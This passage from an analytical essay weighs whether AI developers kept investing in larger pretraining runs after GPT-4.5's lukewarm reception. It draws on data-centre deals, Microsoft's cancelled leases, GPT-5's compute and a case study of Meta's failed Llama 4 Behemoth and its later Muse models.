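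| July 2025 | OpenAI and Oracle agree on 4.5 gigawatts of further Stargate capacity; Zuckerberg presents Prometheus and Hyperion |
| September 2025 | OpenAI announces five more Stargate sites and a letter of intent with Nvidia for 10 gigawatts |
| October 2025 | OpenAI announces chip deals with AMD (6 gigawatts) and Broadcom (10 gigawatts); Anthropic announces more TPU capacity from Google |
| November 2025 | OpenAI agrees to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon; Anthropic commits $50 billion to American computing infrastructure |
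| March 2026 | OpenAI drops the expansion of Abilene, and Microsoft takes it up |
| April 2026 | Anthropic signs for multiple gigawatts of TPUs from 2027; OpenAI says it has contracted 3 gigawatts in 90 days |
| May 2026 | Anthropic leases Colossus 1 |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus discloses its long-term contracts with at least eight suppliers |

Adding up the gigawatts in the later rows might count some capacity twice, because OpenAI could install the chips from one deal in the buildings from another. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic made far larger commitments after GPT-4.5 than before it.

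Some of OpenAI's later deals carried out an older plan. OpenAI had discussed the original Stargate with Microsoft and had also proposed several sites of up to 5 gigawatts to the White House, according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*. The Stargate venture announced in January 2025 was to spend at least $100 billion and possibly $500 billion. OpenAI could have stopped near $100 billion if GPT-4.5 had made it doubt the value of more computing power in general. Its new sites and chip deals in the autumn suggest that it was aiming for $500 billion.

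### What a site's opening date can show

A site can open years after a company decides to build it, so its opening date doesn't show when the company made that decision. Epoch AI found that the sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of total power after construction starts, though some of these times were projections. In 2025, it expected Abilene to reach a gigawatt in July 2026. Someone who didn't know when construction began could have placed the start anywhere from late 2022 to July 2025, so it might have come before or after GPT-4.5's release.

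Companies decide to build before construction starts. Epoch AI dates the start of construction to the first visible work on the land or to local permits, and by then a company has usually chosen the site and begun to arrange its power supply. Epoch AI also assumes that chips are working about 150 days after the roof is finished, unless the power or cooling equipment is late.

Steady growth in the largest site is weak evidence of what companies believed after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a roughly ninefold increase in 22 months. But companies had planned or started much of this capacity, including the first buildings at Abilene and New Carlisle, before February 2025.

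A loss of confidence would show up later because, with the same lead times, a site started in March 2025 would reach a gigawatt between March 2026 and late 2028. Epoch expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, so the size of the largest site may grow more slowly for a while. Doubts in 2025 could explain such a slowdown, but so could the shortage of power. Abilene was late for reasons unrelated to training methods. Cleanview reports that Abilene's third and fourth buildings were due in March 2026 and still weren't working in June, and that power and cooling problems had shut the site down for days at a time during its first winter.

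### Microsoft's cancelled leases

If any company lost faith in larger pretraining runs, it was most likely Microsoft. On 21 February 2025 the American brokerage TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" of data-centre capacity in the United States, let more than a gigawatt of preliminary agreements expire, and walked away from several deals of about 100 MW each. According to *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025), the analysts got this information from Microsoft's suppliers and stressed that their explanation, a possible oversupply of capacity, was only an interpretation.

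TD Cowen's first report came out six days before GPT-4.5. In a second note on 26 March, TD Cowen estimated that Microsoft had abandoned 2 gigawatts of planned leases over the previous six months, so the pullback began around September 2024. Public disappointment with GPT-4.5 can't have started it, but Microsoft may have had private information about the model, since OpenAI had trained it on Microsoft's computers.

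In a March note, TD Cowen attributed Microsoft's drop in new leasing mainly to a decision "to not support incremental Open AI training workloads," according to Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say*. The analysts still thought Microsoft had more capacity than it needed. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft had leased heavily in 2023 and early 2024, based on a forecast that included more work for OpenAI, and that some of the space was unsuitable for ordinary cloud customers. According to Computer Weekly, TD Cowen thought Microsoft was postponing other leases to keep enough space for cloud services and inference.

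Microsoft was pulling back specifically from training for OpenAI. In January 2025 the company had agreed to let OpenAI buy computing from Microsoft's competitors, while keeping the right to match their offers. OpenAI went to Oracle and others for more capacity, and TD Cowen judged that the overall effect on data centre demand was neutral. Google took over some of Microsoft's abandoned capacity abroad, and Meta did the same in the United States, according to Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*.

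In April, Microsoft confirmed that it was "slowing or pausing" some construction, including a $1 billion project in Ohio, as Fortune (2025) reported. It planned to keep two of the three Ohio sites as farmland. Throughout these months, it said it would still spend more than $80 billion on infrastructure in the year to June 2025.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, explained the pause on the Dwarkesh Podcast in late 2025. He said the company had been increasing training capacity for OpenAI's models tenfold every 18 months and intended to continue. But he said it also needed places to run the models for customers around the world and didn't want to "just be a hoster for one company." Nor did it want to build several gigawatts for one generation of Nvidia chips when the next would need different power and cooling.

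Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who joined the interview, said his firm had lowered its forecast of Microsoft's capacity by 2028 from 12–13 gigawatts to about 9.5. He asked why Microsoft hadn't built the missing capacity and used it for its own products. Nadella replied that he might want it in Europe, India or the United Arab Emirates, partly because of laws about where data may be stored, and might want to spread it over 2027 and 2028.

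Nadella was explaining the decision a year later and had an interest in making it look deliberate. Still, his account fits the analysts' finding that some of the surplus was in places that didn't suit cloud customers. His worry about committing to one model design also suggests he was uncertain about future training methods, not that he thought training was no longer worthwhile.

Microsoft's later building is hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of faith in training. By the time of the interview, it was renting computing capacity from Iris Energy, Nebius and Lambda. It had also opened Fairwater Atlanta, which it described as part of a network for training a single model across several sites. It had paused a Wisconsin project that TD Cowen believed was for OpenAI, but now plans more than 2 gigawatts in that state.

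### A smaller run for GPT-5

OpenAI kept ordering more computing capacity in 2025 while apparently making its main training run smaller. Each whole-numbered GPT model had previously used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, according to the publication Transformer. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

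Epoch's explanation is that post-training still cost so little compared with pretraining that tripling it added only about 2 per cent to the total. New methods that appeared around September 2024 made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining, so OpenAI had good reason to focus on post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to GPT-4.5, which Epoch suspects began as an attempt at GPT-5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because it would have needed many experiments on a slow model and a lot of suitable training data. Anthropic was ahead in programming, and customers had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released it as GPT-5 in August 2025.

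Epoch didn't expect this to last. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from a hundredth of pretraining compute to equal it in eight months, after which further increases would be expensive. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, though it warned that developers might run short of text or of tasks for reinforcement learning.

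The prediction about total compute was probably right. Axios reported that OpenAI called Astra's training run its largest ever. If that refers to compute and not only to the number of chips, Astra used more compute than either earlier model. Epoch had left open whether the increase would come from pretraining or reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't settle it.

GPT-5 is good evidence that OpenAI's building plans did not depend on the size of its next pretraining run, but weaker evidence about the runs it expected to do later. A company can reasonably choose a smaller run for its next model while ordering chips for a much larger one two years later. Epoch pointed out that companies had kept building while training runs grew more slowly, so they would have plenty of computing power if they returned to larger runs.

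### Other reasons to order more after February 2025

Three other changes make it hard to tell how GPT-4.5 affected the orders. The first is that reasoning models gave companies a new use for chips just as GPT-4.5 raised doubts about larger pretraining runs. These models require computing power for reinforcement learning, and they usually generate much more text for each answer. A company that had lost all interest in larger pretraining runs in February 2025 could have increased its orders for this reason alone.

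Customer demand was also rising steeply. Quartz reported that on the day of GPT-4.5's release, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "out of GPUs" and couldn't yet offer the model to subscribers on its cheaper plans. Anthropic (2026) wrote in April 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Its TPU agreement that month would have made sense even if it had planned no larger pretraining run.

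Rivalry also gave companies a reason to keep building. In 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told employees in a memo that the company had a "real structural advantage" over Anthropic because it had acted faster to secure computing, according to Cleanview. A company that sees computing as an advantage over its rivals may buy more after a disappointing model, because staying ahead in something else becomes more urgent.

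Economists can't estimate GPT-4.5's effect on building plans by comparing OpenAI's orders with those of a similar company that hadn't seen the model, because no such company exists. GPT-4.5 was public, and all the large developers could test it, adopt reasoning methods and watch one another's purchases.

### Total compute and pretraining

The comparison is fairly strong evidence that the companies continued to believe in more compute. In early 2025 much of Stargate was still a plan, so they had many chances to cut back cheaply. Microsoft gave up 2 gigawatts, which shows that a large buyer could do so. OpenAI and Anthropic instead signed larger contracts, and Google and Meta took over space that Microsoft had given up. OpenAI's rising research spending and its larger run for Astra suggest that the companies also continued to believe in more *training* compute.

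The orders alone are very weak evidence that a company believes in larger pretraining runs. In the earlier example with invented numbers, seeing a company build a site raised the probability that it held this belief only from 50 to 56 per cent. An increase in orders after February 2025 should be even weaker evidence, because most companies without this belief would probably also have ordered more to serve customers and run reinforcement learning.

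The training runs are more informative, and they suggest that pretraining runs stopped growing for a time after GPT-4.5 and then grew again. GPT-5 was probably smaller than GPT-4.5. Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to xAI's chart. If the chart compares FLOP, pretraining used about half of the estimated total, or 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to the higher estimates for GPT-4.5. In 2026 OpenAI pretrained on 75,000 GPUs or more, and Musk reportedly listed a Grok model with 10 trillion parameters.

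Colossus 2 is the only gigawatt-scale site where both the purchase and a reported larger pretraining run clearly came after GPT-4.5. xAI bought the warehouse within weeks of the release and, if Musk's list is accurate, was pretraining much larger models there a year later. Most of the other sites that companies chose after February 2025, including OpenAI's in New Mexico and Michigan, won't be finished until 2028, so there are no training runs yet to show whether they were built for larger pretraining.

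## Meta as a case: large clusters and a failed large model

Meta also had a disappointing large model in 2025. On 5 April, five weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. Meta then put new people in charge of its AI work, announced two of the industry's largest sites and roughly doubled its capital spending.

### The size of Behemoth's run

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes Behemoth as a mixture-of-experts model with nearly 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active for each token. Meta was pretraining it on 32,000 GPUs with 8-bit numbers. The training data for the Llama 4 models came to more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video. If Behemoth saw 30 trillion tokens, its training compute was

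6 × (288 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The token count is the least certain part of the estimate, because Meta gave it for the overall data mixture and not for Behemoth. Meta trained Scout and Maverick, the two smaller models it released that day, on 40 trillion and 22 trillion tokens, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Those figures would put Behemoth's training compute between 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

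Behemoth was therefore large in parameters but not in training compute. At 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it used about 2.5 times as much as GPT-4, from 2023, and about a tenth as much as Grok 4. Its compute was also below both estimates for GPT-4.5. In a comment on *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, Nesov estimated that the run used only 1.3 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest earlier model. He thought the mixture-of-experts design might make it worth four times as much.

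Meta also reported that each GPU performed 390 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 32,000 GPUs would finish the run in about 48 days. If they were H100s, as Nesov assumed, utilisation was only about 20 per cent. An H100 using 16-bit numbers reaches about the same speed at 40 per cent utilisation, so Meta gained almost no speed from the faster 8-bit format. Nesov attributed the low utilisation to the difficulty of training mixture-of-experts models.

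He also thought Meta should have had at least 100,000 H100s for the run, three times as many as it used. But Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's total. If that stock tripled during the year, as the world's did, Meta started 2025 with about 770,000, and Behemoth used 4 per cent of them.

Recommendation and advertising systems probably used about half of Meta's chips, in which case Behemoth's share of the remaining chips was 8 per cent. These systems are large neural networks of the same general kind as language models, and Meta says they have substantially increased the time people spend on Facebook and Instagram. Meta could probably have found more chips for Behemoth, though perhaps not in one coherent cluster.

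### Delays and explanations

The day before Meta launched Llama 4, MT Newswires' *Meta Platforms Plans to Debut Llama 4 AI Model in April* (2025) relayed a report that Meta had repeatedly delayed the models because they did worse than expected on technical tests. Six weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Behemoth was late too. Meta had planned to release it in April, then in June, and then in the autumn or later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*. Nusca's *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) notes that Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

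The Journal's unnamed sources said engineers were struggling to improve the model and some staff doubted it was enough of an advance to release. Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ* adds that "training challenges" had held back the model's performance, but does not explain them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025), Meta worried that Behemoth would not live up to the company's public claims about it.

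Meta had claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several maths and science tests. Outsiders can't check this, and they have reason to doubt it. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said that Llama 4's test results "were fudged a little bit" (quoted in Williams, 2026, *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*). Meta had tuned special versions of the models for well-known tests and then released different ones.

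| Claim | Who made it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters and was still training in April 2025 | Meta | Confirmed |
| Meta moved the release from April to June and then to autumn or later | The Journal's unnamed sources | Unconfirmed |
| Engineers struggled to improve the model | The Journal's unnamed sources | Unconfirmed |
| Llama 4 failed because Meta organised the team badly | Zuckerberg, September 2026 | On the record, but about Llama 4 in general |
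| Meta scrapped Behemoth | Blaze Media and a personal website | Consistent with its never having appeared, but neither cites a statement from Meta |

Blaze Media's *The price tag on Mark Zuckerberg's bid for 'superintelligence'* doesn't say why Meta scrapped the model, but the website's *Llama 4* page gives poor performance as the reason.

In its own announcement, Meta mentioned trouble with the later stages of training. It had to throw out 95 per cent of Behemoth's fine-tuning examples, compared with about half for the smaller models, and rebuild its reinforcement learning software. The changes it made over the next year suggest problems with pretraining too. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta said it had improved its model architecture, its data selection and the way it adjusts weights during pretraining. It was probably unhappy with all three, although it did not connect the changes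 to Behemoth.

Zuckerberg has blamed the way he organised the work. In an interview on 25 September 2026, reported by 龙 in *扎克伯格谈Muse*, he called the period after Llama 4 the scariest moment because he had thought Meta was on track. He said he had set up the project like Instagram's recommendation system, with hundreds of people or more working in parallel, but had since concluded that a language model needs a small, close team.

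*Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025) reports that critics inside and outside Meta saw Behemoth's delay as a possible sign that large models had stopped improving. Behemoth is weak evidence for that view because it used less compute than GPT-4.5, ran at low utilisation and came from a team that Zuckerberg considered badly organised. Meta could reasonably conclude that it had carried out the run poorly and learned little about the value of larger runs.

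### New staff and new sites

Meta put $14.3 billion into Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and head of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. A few of its pay offers to researchers exceeded $1 billion, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026). The lab also considered replacing Llama, which Meta had let anyone download, with closed models, according to TBPN's *Meta announces Prometheus* (2025).

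Meta had announced Hyperion's site seven months before Zuckerberg presented Prometheus and Hyperion in July 2025, so only part of that plan can have been a reaction to Llama 4's failure. The rush at Prometheus is easier to connect with that failure. Meta put some chips in tents without diesel generators to get them running sooner, and SemiAnalysis thought Meta might have to shut them down on the hottest summer days. The missing generators, like the lower availability that OpenAI accepts at its own sites, suggest that the chips are for training but don't show which stage of training.

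### What Meta told investors

Meta's capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025, and the company expects to spend $135–145 billion in 2026 (Meta, 2026). Both figures include equipment for recommendations and advertising.

In October 2025 Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity" in case superintelligence came early. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Forecasts Bigger Capital Costs Next Year* reports him saying that if it came late, Meta would use the extra computing in its existing business and, at worst, build more slowly for a while. He also said the existing business could profitably use much more computing than it was getting, according to Mint's *Meta still has a lot to prove in AI race*.

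This is the option-value argument again, with advertising as the second use, so Meta's purchases are weaker evidence of belief in larger pretraining runs than those of a company that sells only AI. In the earlier example with invented numbers, if recommendation systems raise a non-believer's probability of building from 0.7 to 0.8, the purchase raises an observer's estimate that the company believes in larger runs from 50 to only 53 per cent.

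However, Meta's managers don't seem to have considered the spending safe. In *Muse Wonder*, on the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), Zuckerberg recalled preparing to commit $100 billion or $200 billion at the end of 2025, when "we haven't seen the models yet", and asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Failure would not have been so costly if the advertising business could have used all the new chips profitably.

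Meta's capital spending has also begun to exceed the cash its business brings in. In July 2025 Zuckerberg said the company had enough capital to build the sites without outside money, according to Mezha.Media's *Meta створює суперкомп’ютери потужністю понад 1 ГВт для розвитку штучного суперінтелекту*. That October Meta agreed to a $27 billion deal with the investment firm Blue Owl to fund a single data centre. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion and it spent $34.9 billion on capital projects, a shortfall of $2.1 billion. It still had $82 billion in cash and securities, and it has created a class of non-voting shares that it can sell to raise more, according to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026).

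### Muse Spark and Muse Wonder

The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta said it had rebuilt its pretraining methods over nine months, and that it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. It estimated this by fitting a scaling law to results from a series of small models and calculating how much compute the new methods would need to match Maverick.

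The claim is about how much compute Meta's new methods would need to match Maverick, not how much Muse Spark's own training run used. The Decoder confused the two when it reported that Muse Spark matched Maverick with over ten times less compute. By the usual formula, Maverick took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the new methods could match it with about 2 × 10²³. Muse Spark was a much better model and may have taken far more. *Life After Llama* reported that Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's number of parameters or training data, and that the model ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking.

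More efficient methods don't by themselves show whether a company wants larger runs, because it could use them to save compute or to get a better model from the same amount. But Meta listed pretraining first among three ways of improving its models, ahead of reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer. It called Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder" and said that larger models were in development. Fortune (2026) reports that each generation is meant to confirm the methods before Meta builds larger models. Meta also named Hyperion among its investments in further scaling. These statements are much better evidence of a plan for larger pretraining runs than Zuckerberg's talk of superintelligence in 2025, because in them Meta described a method and named the stage of training.

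Meta updated the model in July and again in September. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Meta claimed that the September version, Muse Spark 1.3, had more or less caught up with its rivals.

Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full followed on 12 October. Meta said it trained both at its "gigawatt-scale Prometheus data center", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Epoch AI put the site's computing equipment at only 471 MW that month, and Meta probably had less available during training.

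Even part of Prometheus could do far more than the cluster that trained Behemoth. With 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips as fast as a GB200 could repeat Behemoth's whole run in about six days. Pretraining Muse Wonder on that many chips for a month would have taken about five times Behemoth's compute, but it is unknown whether Meta did this. Zuckerberg said only that reaching this point took "a large amount of compute and investment", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI 'frontier'* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) gives no compute figure. Meta credited both pretraining and reinforcement learning for the improvement, but "trained" at Prometheus could refer to either, as it could in OpenAI's statements about Abilene.

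Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. The basic Muse Wonder scored 52. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* also reports that Meta will use Wonder to build specialised models for all users of its Muse app. Meta used Behemoth in a similar way, training Maverick partly to imitate its outputs. A company can therefore benefit from a large pretraining run even if most of its customers never use the resulting model.

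Meta now has to divide its chips between training models and serving customers. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada used its personal agent app, Muse, in the first six weeks. Meta has not launched the agent worldwide because it needs so much computing. Li expects the total cost of serving it to rise, even if each unit of work becomes more than ten times cheaper within a year, as she also expects, according to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026).

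### Belief in scale or money to spare

After Llama 4, Meta replaced its managers and methods but kept building, which fits a company that blamed its own execution and still believed in scale. According to 龙's account of the September interview, Zuckerberg said that Meta was building a training cluster of about 5 gigawatts and that enough computing could reach artificial general intelligence by "brute force". He was speaking after Muse had become popular, and blaming organisation also helps Meta justify spending more. But Meta had acted on a similar view before it knew whether the new team would succeed.

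Meta's advertising profits are a good explanation for why it could afford the risk. They may be enough to explain its spending in early 2025, but they explain less of the later increase. Li's warning suggests that the existing business was only a partial fallback. The Muse app's users can't have prompted the commitment Zuckerberg described, because the app came out about nine months later, though Meta may have hoped for a product like it. Fear of falling behind remains a strong alternative explanation, since Meta's models had just failed while its rivals' improved.

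Meta's case is fairly good evidence that the company believes in more training compute. The evidence that it believes in larger *pretraining* runs is weaker and comes mostly from the account of Muse Spark's methods, which appeared a year after Behemoth and several months after Zuckerberg committed the money. Meta may have ordered the chips first and become confident about pretraining later, once its small models showed that the new methods worked.

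Zuckerberg also has unusual control over Meta, and the new non-voting shares will help him keep it. His control makes it easier to tell whose belief the spending reflects, but harder to apply the case to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on outside investors, who might not have financed a second attempt after a failure like Llama 4.

Behemoth can't show how any of these companies would react to a large run that went well technically but produced little improvement. Meta may face that situation if it pretrains a much larger model with its new methods and sees only a small gain. It would then have to decide how much of Hyperion to finish.
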